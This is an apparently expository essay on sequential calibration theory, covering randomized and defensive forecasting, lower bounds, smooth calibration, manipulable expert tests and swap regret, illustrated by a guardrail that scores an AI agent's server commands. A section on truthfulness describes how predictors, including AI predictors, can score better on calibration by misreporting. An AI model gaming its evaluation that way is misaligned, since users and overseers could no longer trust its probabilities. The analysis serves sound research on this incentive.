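The adversary that defeats every visible forecast only needs to know whether today's forecast is below 50%. A forecaster can hide this by drawing each forecast at random and revealing it only after the adversary has chosen the outcome. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who draws with the right odds can bring its probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies on any sequence of outcomes. The proof assumes nothing about where the sequence comes from.

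Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that journal after journal rejected the 1991 technical report without review because the result "cannot be true". It took seven years to appear in print.

### The rules of the game

The theorem is about a game of T rounds between a forecaster and an adversary. Before it starts, the forecaster settles on a finite list of allowed forecasts, such as 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. Each round then has three steps:

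1. The forecaster looks at all past forecasts and outcomes, chooses odds for the allowed forecasts and draws one of them.
2. The adversary decides whether the event happens. It knows the whole history and the forecaster's method, so it can work out the odds, but it does not know the draw.
3. Both players see the draw and the outcome.

The adversary's score is the calibration error after the last round. Because the forecasts are random, the guarantee applies to the expected error. The adversary is still very strong. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes it as seeing everything the forecaster does except its randomization. It may toss coins, follow a pattern for a year and then drop it, or penalize the forecaster for a forecast it made a thousand rounds earlier.

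### Hart's proof

Sergiu Hart found a short proof in 1995. It begins with an easier game, in which the adversary must reveal its strategy in advance. The strategy may involve chance, but the forecaster can calculate the exact probability p of the event in every round. The forecaster announces the allowed forecast nearest to p, so its only errors come from rounding and chance.

Let the N allowed forecasts be 1/(2N), 3/(2N) and so on up to (2N − 1)/(2N). Every p in [0, 1] is within 1/(2N) of one of them, so rounding adds at most T/(2N) to the calibration error over T rounds.

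For the effect of luck, take one allowed forecast and add up the differences between outcome and p over all the rounds in which the forecaster announces it. Given the history, each difference has an expected value of zero. The product of two different terms therefore also averages zero, and the expected square of the sum is the sum of the expected squares. Each of these is p(1 − p), which never exceeds 1/4. If the forecaster expects to use this forecast n times, the expected square of the sum is at most n/4, and the expected size of the sum is at most ½√n. The total over all N forecasts is largest when the forecaster uses them equally often, T/N times each, which gives N × ½√(T/N) = ½√(NT). Altogether,

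expected calibration error ≤ T/(2N) + ½√(NT)

A finer grid makes the first term smaller and the second larger. At N = T^(1/3), both terms are ½T^(2/3), so the bound is T^(2/3). For a million rounds, the forecaster has 100 allowed forecasts and an expected error of at most 10,000, or 1% per round. If the grid stays fixed as T grows, the rounding part of the average error stays at 1/(2N) while the luck part shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Gupta and Ramdas proved that, for a fixed tolerance of this kind, no method can improve on 1/√T in general.

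A forecaster that knows the true probabilities is calibrated, but knowing them is an even stronger assumption than realizability. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem makes it possible to drop this assumption. The theorem applies to two-player games in which each side has finitely many deterministic strategies and may randomize over them. If the forecaster has a reply to every strategy of the adversary that keeps the expected error at or below some level, then it also has a single randomized strategy that keeps the expected error at or below that level against every adversary, without knowing which one it faces.

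Hart points out that this kind of inference usually fails. For example, every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children. The inference works here because the grid and the fixed number of rounds make the game finite, and because the forecaster may randomize.

The theorem proves that the strategy exists but doesn't construct it. Solving the game directly is infeasible even when the game is tiny. With two allowed forecasts and ten rounds, a deterministic adversary must specify an outcome for each of 349,525 possible histories, which gives it 2^349,525 possible strategies.

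### Randomizing between neighbours

Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a rule that needs only a running tally for each allowed forecast. The allowed forecasts are now 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. The error of a forecast is the frequency of the event in the rounds with that forecast, minus the forecast itself, and it counts as zero while the forecast is unused. In each round, the forecaster does the following:

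1. If some allowed forecast has an error of exactly zero, announce it.
2. Otherwise, go up the list from 0 to the first forecast with a negative error. The one just below it has a positive error. Draw one of these two neighbours, with chances inversely proportional to the sizes of their errors.

The second step always finds a pair. An event can't happen less than 0% or more than 100% of the time, so a nonzero error is positive at the bottom of the list and negative at the top. Its sign must therefore change somewhere in between.

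Take N = 4, so that the allowed chances of rain are 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. All errors start at zero, and the forecaster tries each forecast once. An adversary that knows the rule can see these five forecasts coming. It makes it rain after 0%, 25% and 50%, and keeps it dry after 75% and 100%. The errors are then +1, +0.75, +0.5, −0.75 and −1, a total of 4, or 0.8 per round. From round 6 on, the forecaster usually has a draw to hide. Here is one way the next four rounds could go, if the adversary always picks the outcome that raises the expected total error the most:

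| Round | Chance of announcing 50% | Chance of announcing 75% | Draw | Outcome | New error at 50% | New error at 75% | Average error per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 40% | 75% | rain | +0.50 | −0.25 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 33% | 67% | 50% | dry | 0 | −0.25 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 100% | 0% | 50% | rain | +0.17 | −0.25 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 60% | 40% | 75% | rain | +0.17 | −0.08 | 0.39 |

The draws in this run favor the forecaster, but it doesn't need lucky draws. In round 6, on average, the total error rises by 0.2 if it rains and doesn't change if it stays dry. The expected error per round therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.7 or less, whichever the adversary chooses.

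A line of algebra explains why. Call the two neighbours c₁ and c₂, their errors e₁ and e₂, the chances of drawing them p₁ and p₂, and the outcome a, which is 1 for rain and 0 for dry. Multiply the old error of the announced forecast by the new miss, a minus the forecast. A negative product means that the new round offsets the old error. The expected product is

p₁e₁(a − c₁) + p₂e₂(a − c₂) = (p₁e₁ + p₂e₂)(a − c₂) + p₁e₁(c₂ − c₁)

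The forecaster chose the odds so that p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ = 0, which removes the only term on the right-hand side that contains the outcome. The adversary therefore cannot influence the expected product, and the remaining term is small because the neighbours are only 1/N apart.

From this, Foster and Hart derive a long-run expected average error of at most 1/(2N), which is 12.5% for the grid in the example and 1% for N = 50. No rule can do better on the same grid, because an adversary can make it rain with probability 1/(2N), halfway between the two lowest forecasts. If N grows with T at the right rate, their argument again gives a total error of order T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor.

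The rule uses no weather data. Foster and Hart call the method "backcasting" because it chooses each forecast to correct for calibration errors in the earlier ones.

Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, had reached a very similar rule through David Blackwell's theory of games in which the payoff is a list of numbers instead of a single number. Here the list records, for each forecast, how far the observed frequency lies above or below a small interval around it, weighted by how often the forecaster has used it. The forecaster wants the running average of these lists to approach a target region where no entry is positive. Blackwell's 1956 theorem gives a condition under which the forecaster can achieve this. The forecaster needs odds for choosing the next forecast that keep the expected payoff no further out than the point of the target nearest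 the current average, measured along the line from that average to that point, whatever the opponent does. If such odds exist for every possible average, the running average approaches the target. A suitable random choice between two neighbouring forecasts always meets the condition.

Foster remarks that the randomization hides only the last digit of the forecast. On a grid of whole percentages, the adversary may know that today's forecast will be 30% or 31%, and the guarantee still holds. This small amount of secrecy matters because calibration error is calculated separately for forecasts of 30% and 31%, however similar they are.

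### Defensive forecasting

A theory of betting leads to the same result. In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005) imagine a gambler, Skeptic, who bets against the forecasts. They turn a statistical test of the forecasts into a betting strategy that makes Skeptic rich if the forecasts fail the test. The forecaster then chooses forecasts against which this strategy makes no money.

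For a yes-or-no event, suppose that Skeptic announces a stake s(p) for every forecast p the forecaster might make. A positive stake is a bet on the event, a negative stake is a bet against it, and Skeptic gains s(p) × (outcome − p). If s changes continuously with p, the forecaster can always choose a forecast that keeps Skeptic's capital from growing, whatever the outcome. If s(p) is zero for some p, the forecaster can announce that p, and Skeptic has no bet. If s is positive everywhere, the forecaster announces 100%, and Skeptic can at best break even. If s is negative everywhere, the forecaster announces 0%, and Skeptic can again at best break even.

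*Predictions as statements and decisions* credits Akimichi Takemura with the first version, in 2004, of a lemma that extends this well beyond yes-or-no events. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* describes how to turn any law of probability that has an explicit betting strategy behind it into a forecasting method that satisfies the law. For calibration, when the forecast is p, Skeptic bets on rain if it has rained more often than forecast on past days with forecasts close to p, and against rain if it has rained less often. A forecaster that prevents Skeptic from winning much with this strategy also keeps its forecasts close to the frequency of rain on days with similar forecasts.

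These forecasts are deterministic, so the forecaster could announce them before the adversary moves. They escape the adversary of the last section only because Skeptic's stake is a continuous function of the forecast. A Skeptic whose stake could jump might bet on rain at 49.9% and against it at 50%, with no forecast in between at which the stake is zero. Against this Skeptic, the forecaster has to choose at random between forecasts on either side of the jump. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) traces the randomized kind back to Foster and Vohra's theorem and the continuous kind back to Levin. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025), a tutorial, shows that many notions of calibration follow from the same idea of correcting past mistakes.

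### Why the best rate is hard to find

For over two decades, nobody improved on the T^(2/3) upper bound. An adversary that tosses a fair coin every round forces an error of order √T, since the number of heads typically differs from T/2 by about that much. Ignoring constants, these two rates give average errors of 1% and 0.1% after a million rounds.

An honest forecaster can't avoid an error on the order of T^(2/3), but this doesn't prove that every forecaster must have that much error, because a dishonest one can sometimes do better. Suppose the adversary divides a million rounds into 100 blocks of 10,000 and makes it rain with probability 1% in the first block, 2% in the second, and so on up to 100%. If a forecaster announces the true probability, the frequency of rain will differ slightly from it by chance in almost every block, and the expected errors add up to about 3,100. A dishonest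 forecaster that announces 50.5% in every round has an expected error of only about 330, because the overall frequency of rain is very close to 50.5%.

*Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (Qiao and Valiant, 2020) gives the adversary two ways to counter the dishonest forecaster. One uses the fact that this forecaster's calibration error is small at the end but large in the middle. After 25 blocks, it has rained about 13% of the time against a forecast of 50.5%. The adversary can then abandon its plan and keep the weather dry for all the remaining rounds, so the rain that would have reduced the error never comes. In general, at least half of the calibration error at any moment comes either from forecasts that were too low or from forecasts that were too high. If they were too low, the adversary makes it rain every day from then on, and none of those gaps can shrink. If they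 were too high, it keeps the weather dry. A forecaster whose error ever reaches B therefore finishes with an error of at least B/2.

Their other device, sidestepping, makes gaps harder to repair. If it has rained too often on days when the forecaster said 50%, the forecaster could close the gap by saying 50% a few more times during a dry spell. So the adversary raises the chance of rain to 75%, where another forecast of 50% would probably widen the gap. If a gap also opens at 75%, the adversary moves to 62.5% or 87.5%, depending on the gap's direction. But each move halves the range of probabilities left to use, and after about log₂ T moves they are too close together for the differences to matter. To force a large error, the adversary has to let the forecaster repair some gaps in exchange for room to create new ones.

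### A board game of pluses and minuses

Qiao and Valiant reduced this trade-off to a game called sign preservation. It is played on a row of n cells, each standing for a range of probabilities, from low on the left to high on the right. A plus in a cell means that the event has happened more often than the forecaster predicted when its forecasts were in that range, and a minus means less often. The pointer, who plays the adversary's role, picks an empty cell. The labeler, who plays the forecaster's, removes every minus to the left of that cell and every plus to the right, then puts a sign of its choice in the cell. The pointer tries to have as many signs as possible in the row at the end.

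The rule for removing signs follows from how the forecaster corrects past errors. If it has rained too often on days with a 70% forecast and the chance of rain is now 50%, the forecaster can predict 70% again and wait for the surplus of rainy days to shrink. The plus sign at 70% can therefore be removed, because it lies to the right of the current cell. Predicting 70% would not reduce a surplus marked by a plus sign at 30%.

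On a board with seven cells, the pointer first chooses cell 4, and the labeler puts a plus there. The pointer then chooses cell 6, to the right, which leaves the plus safe, and the labeler puts a minus there. Next the pointer chooses cell 5, between them, and again neither sign can be removed. All three signs survive, but no empty cell remains between them. This strategy, called sidestepping, preserves only about log₂ n signs on n cells. Qiao and Valiant found a much better strategy for the pointer, which sacrifices some signs. It implies that an adversary can force a calibration error of order T^0.528, the first lower bound above √T.

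Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, then changed the game so that the pointer can reuse cells the labeler has emptied, and the labeler can choose which of the removable signs to take away. They proved that a good strategy for the pointer in this version can be turned into an adversary, and a good strategy for the labeler into a forecaster. If the labeler can keep the number of surviving signs to the order of n^(1−ε) after n rounds on n cells, for some positive ε, then a forecaster exists whose error is of order T^(2/3 − ε/18).

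Dagan and colleagues found such a strategy by splitting the board in half, and each half in half again. A pointer that keeps switching between the halves loses signs at every switch. The hard case is a pointer that fills the left half and then moves permanently to the right. That move erases all the minuses on the left, so the labeler can use more minuses on the right and fewer pluses. The saving is small, but it recurs at every scale. The strategy therefore improves on the T^(2/3) upper bound, though they did not calculate by how much. They also raised the lower bound to T^0.54389, using an adversary that ignores the forecasts.

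Their forecaster came from a minimax argument like Hart's, which proved that it existed without giving an algorithm. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, July 2026) turned it into one. The original construction requires the adversary's true probability in each round. Zhang's version uses its own estimates instead and corrects their errors with a method based on Blackwell's theorem. It runs in polynomial time, but the number of steps grows like T^(7/2) times a logarithm. If the constant were one, a million rounds would take at least 10²¹ steps, or about 30,000 years at a billion steps per second. Foster and Hart's two-neighbour rule has a slightly worse rate but needs only one pass through a short list each round.

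In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, supplied the missing number. They simplified the labeler's strategy until they could search for good settings by computer, and obtained an error of order T^0.662942288. The following table turns the exponents into average errors after a million rounds, ignoring constants:

| Result | Kind of bound | Total error | Average error |
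|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and Vohra | a forecaster achieves it | T^(2/3) | 1.0% |
| Dai and Fishelson | a forecaster achieves it | T^0.6629 | 0.95% |
| Dagan and colleagues | no forecaster can beat it | T^0.54389 | 0.18% |
| Qiao and Valiant | no forecaster can beat it | T^0.528 | 0.15% |
| Fair coin tosses | no forecaster can beat it | T^(1/2) | 0.10% |

The progress since 1998 matters far more for theory than for practice, because constant factors could easily cancel the improvement from 1.0% to 0.95%. The server guardrail blocks commands with a risk above 1%, so an average error of 1% is as large as its threshold. Over a million commands, an average error of that size allows 10,000 losses after forecasts of 0%.

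### Forgiving small differences

Part of the difficulty is that calibration error scores each distinct forecast separately, however close it is to the others. Suppose that it rains on five of ten days. A forecaster that says 50% every day has an error of zero. Another says 50.01% on the first day, 50.02% on the second, and so on up to 50.10%. Each of its forecasts is compared with the outcome of a single day, so the error is about 0.5 per day and about 5 in total, although nobody would act differently on these forecasts.

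Distance from calibration avoids this problem by measuring how much someone would have to change the forecasts, in hindsight, to make them perfectly calibrated. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, proposed it for predictors that face a fixed distribution, and Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, adapted it to sequences. For forecasts p₁, …, p_T it is the smallest possible value of

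|p₁ − q₁| + … + |p_T − q_T|

where q₁, …, q_T are forecasts with a calibration error of zero on the same outcomes. In the ten-day example, changing every forecast to 50% costs 0.0055 in all, so the distance is at most that. It can never exceed the ordinary calibration error, because replacing each forecast by the frequency observed on its days makes the record perfect at exactly that cost.

Smooth calibration pools nearby forecasts instead. A tester assigns every forecast value p a weight f(p) between −1 and 1, and the weights of two forecasts may differ by no more than the forecasts themselves. The smooth calibration error is the largest total that any such tester can reach:

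f(p₁)(x₁ − p₁) + … + f(p_T)(x_T − p_T)

where x₁, …, x_T are the outcomes, 1 or 0. In the ten-day example it is below 0.01, since the weights are almost the same on all ten days and the misses cancel. The two measures are closely related. Half the smooth calibration error is a lower bound on the distance, and Qiao and Zheng proved that the distance exceeds twice the smooth error by at most a term of order √T.

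They also proved that a forecaster can keep the expected distance to calibration at order √T against any adversary, but their proof was again a minimax argument that gives no practical method. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T+1 Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm simple enough to carry out by hand. The algorithm imitates an imaginary forecaster that is allowed to see the outcome before choosing between two neighbouring values on the grid 0, 1/m, 2/m, …, 1.

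For each grid value, the imaginary forecaster keeps a balance, which is the sum of its forecasts at that value minus the number of those rounds in which it rained. Before each round, it finds two neighbouring grid values where the lower one's balance is at most zero and the upper one's is at least zero. If it rains, the forecaster chooses the upper value, whose balance then falls by at most 1. If it stays dry, the forecaster chooses the lower value, whose balance rises by at most 1. Since a balance falls only from zero or above and rises only from zero or below, it always stays between −1 and 1. The imaginary forecaster's calibration error is therefore at most m + 1, the number of grid values.

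The real forecaster can't see the outcome in advance, so it announces either of the two neighbours and updates the imaginary balances afterwards. Its forecast is never more than 1/m from the imaginary one, which adds at most T/m to the distance. With m = √T, the distance is at most 2√T + 1 on every sequence. This bound includes all constants, so after a million rounds the distance is at most 2,001, or about 0.002 per round.

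The algorithm uses no randomness, yet its smooth calibration error stays low even against the adversary that makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Its forecasts are mostly close to 50%, a little below on snowy days and a little above on dry ones. Under ordinary calibration error, every one of these forecasts counts as badly wrong. Smooth calibration groups nearby forecasts together, and it snows on about half the days with forecasts near 50%.

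### The √T limit

Qiao and Zheng showed that a forecaster can beat √T for distance when the outcomes are fair coin tosses. If heads have come up more often than forecast, the forecaster can say 51% for a while, until the surplus disappears. This adds very little to the distance because 51% is so close to the true probability. Against an adversary known to toss a fair coin every round, a forecaster can keep the distance to the order of (log T)^(3/2). Ignoring constants, that is about 50 at a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √T. Qiao and Zheng could force a distance of order T^(1/3), but no more, by letting the adversary stop tossing at a well-chosen moment.

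In November 2026, Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, closed the gap. Some of their proof ideas came from GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. Their adversary keeps track of the surplus S, the number of rainy days so far minus the sum of the forecasts, and makes it rain with probability

1/2 + S/(4r), where r = √T/3

If the surplus reaches r in either direction, the adversary holds it there by making every later day rainy if the surplus is positive and dry if it is negative. The smooth calibration error is then at least r.

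A forecaster that avoids the freeze incurs calibration error in another way. In a game of a million rounds, r is about 333. Suppose the surplus has reached 100, so the chance of rain is 57.5%. To reduce the surplus, the forecaster now has to forecast more than 57.5%, whereas 51% would be enough against a fair coin. When the surplus is −100, it has to forecast less than 42.5% to raise it. Its high forecasts are then systematically too high and its low forecasts too low, and a tester whose weights decrease steadily from low forecasts to high ones detects this. Ji and Gu proved that every forecaster has an expected smooth calibration error of at least 9√T/155. The same bound holds against an adversary that fixes the whole sequence before the game begins.

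The optimal rate for smooth calibration and for distance is therefore √T, although the constants in the upper and lower bounds are still far apart. At a million rounds, the lower bound on the expected distance is about 29, while the simple algorithm guarantees a distance of at most 2,001.

Most real sequences are easier than the ones in these proofs. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments*, note that algorithms built for the worst case tend to be conservative and can do worse than they need to when outcomes are nearly stationary, meaning that their probabilities hardly change over time. A forecaster on a quiet server may therefore do worse because it guards against an adversary that isn't there.

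## What does good calibration show about a forecaster, and what is it worth to a decision-maker?

Suppose that one in 200 of the commands an AI agent proposes for a company's servers would destroy customer records. A guardrail that assigns every command a 0.5% risk is calibrated, but it uses only the long-run average, so it never blocks anything if the threshold for blocking is 1%. Another guardrail assigns a 0.1% risk to 90% of the same commands and a 4.1% risk to the other 10%, which also averages 0.5%. Over 100,000 commands, the first guardrail lets through about 500 destructive ones. The second blocks 10,000 commands and lets through about 90 destructive ones. Both are calibrated, so an operator can't use calibration to choose between them.

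### Calibration and resolution

The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, does separate the two guardrails. Let f be the overall frequency of the event, and let f_c be its frequency in the n_c rounds with forecast c. Then

Brier score = f(1 − f) − Σ (n_c/T)(f_c − f)² + Σ (n_c/T)(f_c − c)²

with the sums running over all forecast values. The term f(1 − f) is the variance of the outcomes, which the forecaster can't change. The sum with the minus sign is the resolution, which is large when the event is much more frequent after some forecasts than after others. The remaining sum measures calibration, with squared gaps in place of absolute ones. A low score is good, so resolution helps and miscalibration hurts.

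On the sticky chain, which repeats its last value 90% of the time, a forecaster that always predicts 50% is calibrated, with a resolution of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25. One that predicts 90% after a 1 and 10% after a 0 is also calibrated, but has a resolution of 0.16 and a Brier score of 0.09. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give an extreme case in which it rains every other day. A forecaster that predicts 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days scores 0, while one that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. They conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

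That is sound advice, but the score is not very sensitive when the event is rare. The constant guardrail scores about 0.00498 and the sorting guardrail about 0.00483, a difference of only 3%, even though the sorting guardrail prevents 82% of the losses.

Foster and Hart also showed that a forecaster can gain calibration without giving up resolution. Their method replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier days with the same forecast. If it has rained on 40% of the days when a forecaster said 70%, the next 70% forecast becomes 40%. On every sequence, this lowers the Brier score in the long run by at least the calibration term. The correction only relabels the forecaster's existing groups of days, so it can't help the forecaster that always says 50% on the sticky chain.

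### Can a test identify an expert?

Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster with no weather data can pass a calibration test by randomizing. A natural response is to look for a stricter test. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) illustrate the problem using a tester, Alice, and a self-proclaimed expert, Bob. Alice wants a test that an expert who states the true probabilities will pass with high probability, say 95%, whatever those probabilities are. The test is manipulable if Bob, who knows the test but nothing about the data, can randomize his forecasts so that he passes with about that same probability on every possible sequence.

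*Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) describes how economists extended the negative result. In 2001, Ehud Lehrer showed that an ignorant forecaster can pass a collection of calibration checks at once, each applied to its own selection of days. In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that uses only the forecasts and outcomes, ends after a fixed number of rounds, and passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Shmaya extended this to tests that use the entire infinite record, except for some pathological tests whose construction requires the axiom of choice.

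Sandroni's theorem follows from the minimax theorem, much as in Hart's proof of calibration. The test can be treated as a game between Bob and nature, in which Bob tries to maximize his probability of passing. If Bob knew the distribution of the sequence in advance, he could state the true probabilities, which pass the test with probability at least 95%. With a fixed number of rounds, nature has finitely many sequences to choose from, so the minimax theorem gives Bob a single randomized strategy that passes with probability at least 95% on every sequence.

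The argument assumes only that the test passes any true expert at least 95% of the time. If Alice makes her test so strict that, whatever strategy Bob uses, he fails more than 5% of the time on some sequence, then the test must also fail some true expert more than 5% of the time.

Financial penalties do not solve the problem either. Suppose Alice pays a fee of 1 for forecasts and charges a fine of 10 if they fail her test. A true expert fails with probability at most 0.05, and so expects to gain at least 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Bob can secure the same expected gain on any sequence, so he accepts the contract too, even though his forecasts may stay far from the true probabilities. Keeping the test secret may not help. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that Bob can also pass a test of this kind that Alice draws at random, if he knows the probability of each draw.

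### Ways to expose an ignorant forecaster

These results cover tests that use only the forecasts Bob makes along the sequence that occurs. Alice could instead ask Bob for a complete theory in advance, with a forecast for every possible history. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test of this kind that a true theory passes with probability one, while any randomizing strategy fails on a topologically large set of sequences. This test would be easier to use on an AI predictor than on a person, since a tester can run a program on histories that never happened.

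However, the test may take too long to expose Bob. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) proved in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* that, for any test that passes the truth, Bob can avoid rejection for any number of rounds chosen in advance with nearly the same probability as a true expert. This holds even if Alice accepts only theories that treat the data as exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same data is equally likely. A developer with a million test questions therefore can't rule out an ignorant predictor by asking for its complete theory.

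Comparing Bob with a rival is more promising. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) check calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. If one expert says 40% and another says 30% on the same days, the frequency on those days can't match both. In the guardrail example, the constant guardrail gives some commands a 0.5% chance of harm, and the sorting guardrail gives the same commands 4.1%. Harm follows 4.1% of them, so the constant guardrail fails the joint test if the test is fine enough to distinguish the two forecasts. Feinberg and Stewart proved that a true expert passes with probability one, and that a false expert tested alongside a true one fails for all but a meagre set of true distributions.

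The test in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) compares the probabilities that two experts assigned to the outcomes that occurred. It identifies the informed expert to any desired precision within a fixed time, unless the two make nearly the same forecasts.

Both results assume that one expert knows the true distribution, which is close to assuming realizability because it puts the truth among the candidates. If neither expert knows it, a stricter version of Feinberg and Stewart's test almost never passes both, but that version can also fail an expert who does know it. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) shows that if the tester has a prior over possible processes, a likelihood test can separate informed from uninformed experts with high probability, but only according to that prior.

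Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, limit Bob's computing power instead. One of their tests reads the outcomes as a number followed by a list of possible prime factors. If the list is correct, the test fails any forecaster who gave it a probability below some small ε after seeing the number. A true expert rarely fails, because a list with a true probability below ε rarely appears. But to pass on every sequence, Bob must pass on those in which the correct factors always appear, so his forecasts must give these factors a probability of at least ε. Anyone could then factor the number by sampling from his forecasts about 1/ε times. So Bob can pass on every sequence only if he can factor large numbers, which Fortnow and Vohra consider unlikely to be feasible.

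This shows that the strategy in Sandroni's theorem may take far too much computation, but Foster and Hart's two-neighbour rule still passes ordinary calibration tests with little computation. The argument also depends on data in which numbers are followed by their prime factors, which server logs don't usually contain.

### When misreporting lowers the error

Calibration measures can also penalize honesty, as they did when the forecaster that always said 50.5% had a lower error than an honest one. In a simpler example from Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, the days come in blocks of three. A fair coin decides whether it rains on the first day of each block, the second is always dry and the third is always rainy. The forecaster knows all this, and can choose between honest and strategic forecasts:

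| Weather over three days | Honest forecasts | Strategic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| rain, dry, rain | 50%, 0%, 100% | 50%, 50%, 100% |
| dry, dry, rain | 50%, 0%, 100% | 50%, 0%, 50% |

The strategic forecaster says 50% on a day that is certain to be dry if the first day was rainy, and on a day that is certain to be rainy if the first day was dry. Rain therefore follows exactly half of its 50% forecasts, so its calibration error is zero. Over 100 blocks, the honest forecaster has an expected calibration error of about 4, because a fair coin rarely lands heads exactly 50 times in 100 tosses. The strategic forecaster gets its better calibration score by giving less useful forecasts, with a total squared error of 50 against the honest forecaster's 25.

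Haghtalab and colleagues call a measure truthful if a forecaster that knows the true probabilities can't score much better by reporting anything else. They found that all the standard calibration measures, including smooth calibration and distance from calibration, are far from truthful. Squared error is truthful, but it doesn't measure calibration, since an honest forecaster of fair coin tosses still scores 0.25 no matter how many tosses there are.

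Their remedy is to include each round with probability one half, compute the smooth calibration error on the included rounds, and average over all selections. The forecaster can't tell which past errors will count, so it gains little by offsetting them with later ones, and honest forecasting is optimal up to a constant factor.

A forecaster that has to give all its forecasts before seeing any outcome can't repair earlier errors, but it can still lower its score by hiding what it knows. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, proved that if such a forecaster replaces all its forecasts with their average, none of the calibration measures then known can rise, whatever the outcomes are. They designed a measure that removes the incentive to misreport. It cuts the range of forecasts at a random point, squares the gap between total forecasts and total outcomes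 on each side, adds the two squares, divides by T² and averages over the cutting point. For independent outcomes y with true probabilities p and forecasts r, the expected squared gap on either side is

E[(Σ(r − y))²] = (Σ(r − p))² + Σp(1 − p)

When we add the two sides, the last term covers every case exactly once, wherever the cut falls, so the forecaster can't influence it. The other term is never negative, and it is zero for an honest forecaster. An honest forecaster therefore has the lowest expected error, but knowing the true probabilities lowers that error only slightly. If the cases are random draws from a population, forecasting the population average for everyone raises the expected error by only the variance of the true probabilities divided by T.

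When outcomes arrive one at a time, no measure that can tell calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones in large samples is exactly truthful. Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*. Suppose a fair coin decides whether it rains on each of the first n days, and rain is certain on the next n. In the rare case that the first n days are all dry, an honest forecaster has predicted a 50% chance of rain n times and seen none. If it keeps saying 50% on the rainy days, instead of the honest 100%, its record becomes perfectly calibrated. A measure that ignores the order of the days must therefore give the dishonest record a better score. Gokul and colleagues extend the argument to measures that take order into account.

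However, a modified score can make the incentive to misreport tiny. Gokul and colleagues subtract an allowance for chance from the smooth calibration error, count negative results as zero, and add a small multiple of the squared error. The relative gain from misreporting then shrinks almost exponentially as T grows.

A developer who trains or selects a predictor for low calibration error on a sequence may therefore reward forecasts that offset past calibration errors over forecasts that give the best estimate for the current question. This matters for a predictor like the Scientist AI, whose users need a 50% forecast to mean that the evidence supports 50%. Training on log loss or squared error avoids this incentive, and developers can still use calibration to check the trained predictor.

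### Acting on calibrated forecasts

Calibration is more useful as a guarantee to people who act on forecasts. The central result is that people have no swap regret if they treat calibrated forecasts as true probabilities and choose the best action accordingly. Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, trace this result to a 1997 paper by Foster and Vohra.

Swap regret is the total a decision-maker could have gained by replacing each action it chose with the single best alternative in all the rounds where it chose that action. An action adds zero to the total if no alternative would have done better.

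The server guardrail has two actions, allow and block. Let a loss of records cost 1 and blocking a command cost 0.01, so that blocking is worthwhile exactly when the risk exceeds 1%. Let p be the forecast, and let x be 1 if the command would cause a loss and 0 otherwise. All allowed commands have p ≤ 0.01, so blocking them all would have saved

Σ(x − 0.01) = Σ(x − p) + Σ(p − 0.01) ≤ Σ(x − p)

All blocked commands have p > 0.01, so allowing them all would have saved

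Σ(0.01 − x) = Σ(p − x) + Σ(0.01 − p) ≤ Σ(p − x)

The two right-hand sides involve different forecast values, so their sum is at most the calibration error. The guardrail's swap regret is therefore at most its calibration error, and is zero if the guardrail is perfectly calibrated. The proof makes no assumption about where the commands come from, but it uses the value of x for blocked commands too, and the operator never observes those values.

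Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues explain in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) that forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if nobody who acts on them has swap regret in any decision task.

When calibration is imperfect, the guarantee can be too weak to use. A calibration error of 1% per round over a million commands allows a swap regret of 10,000, which equals the total loss from blocking every command. A guardrail could forecast 1% every time, allow every command and incur a total loss of 20,000 without violating the bound.

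A forecaster can do better by aiming for low swap regret directly. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) shows how to keep swap regret on the order of √T, up to logarithmic factors, for every decision-maker with bounded payoffs. Ignoring those factors and constants, the regret after a million commands is 1,000, a tenth of the loss from blocking everything.

### Thresholds and finite samples

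Smooth calibration does not give the same protection to someone who acts at a sharp threshold. The simple deterministic algorithm has low smooth calibration error even against the adversary that makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below 50%. But a driver who fits snow chains when the forecast is 50% or higher would fit them on every dry day and on none of the snowy ones.

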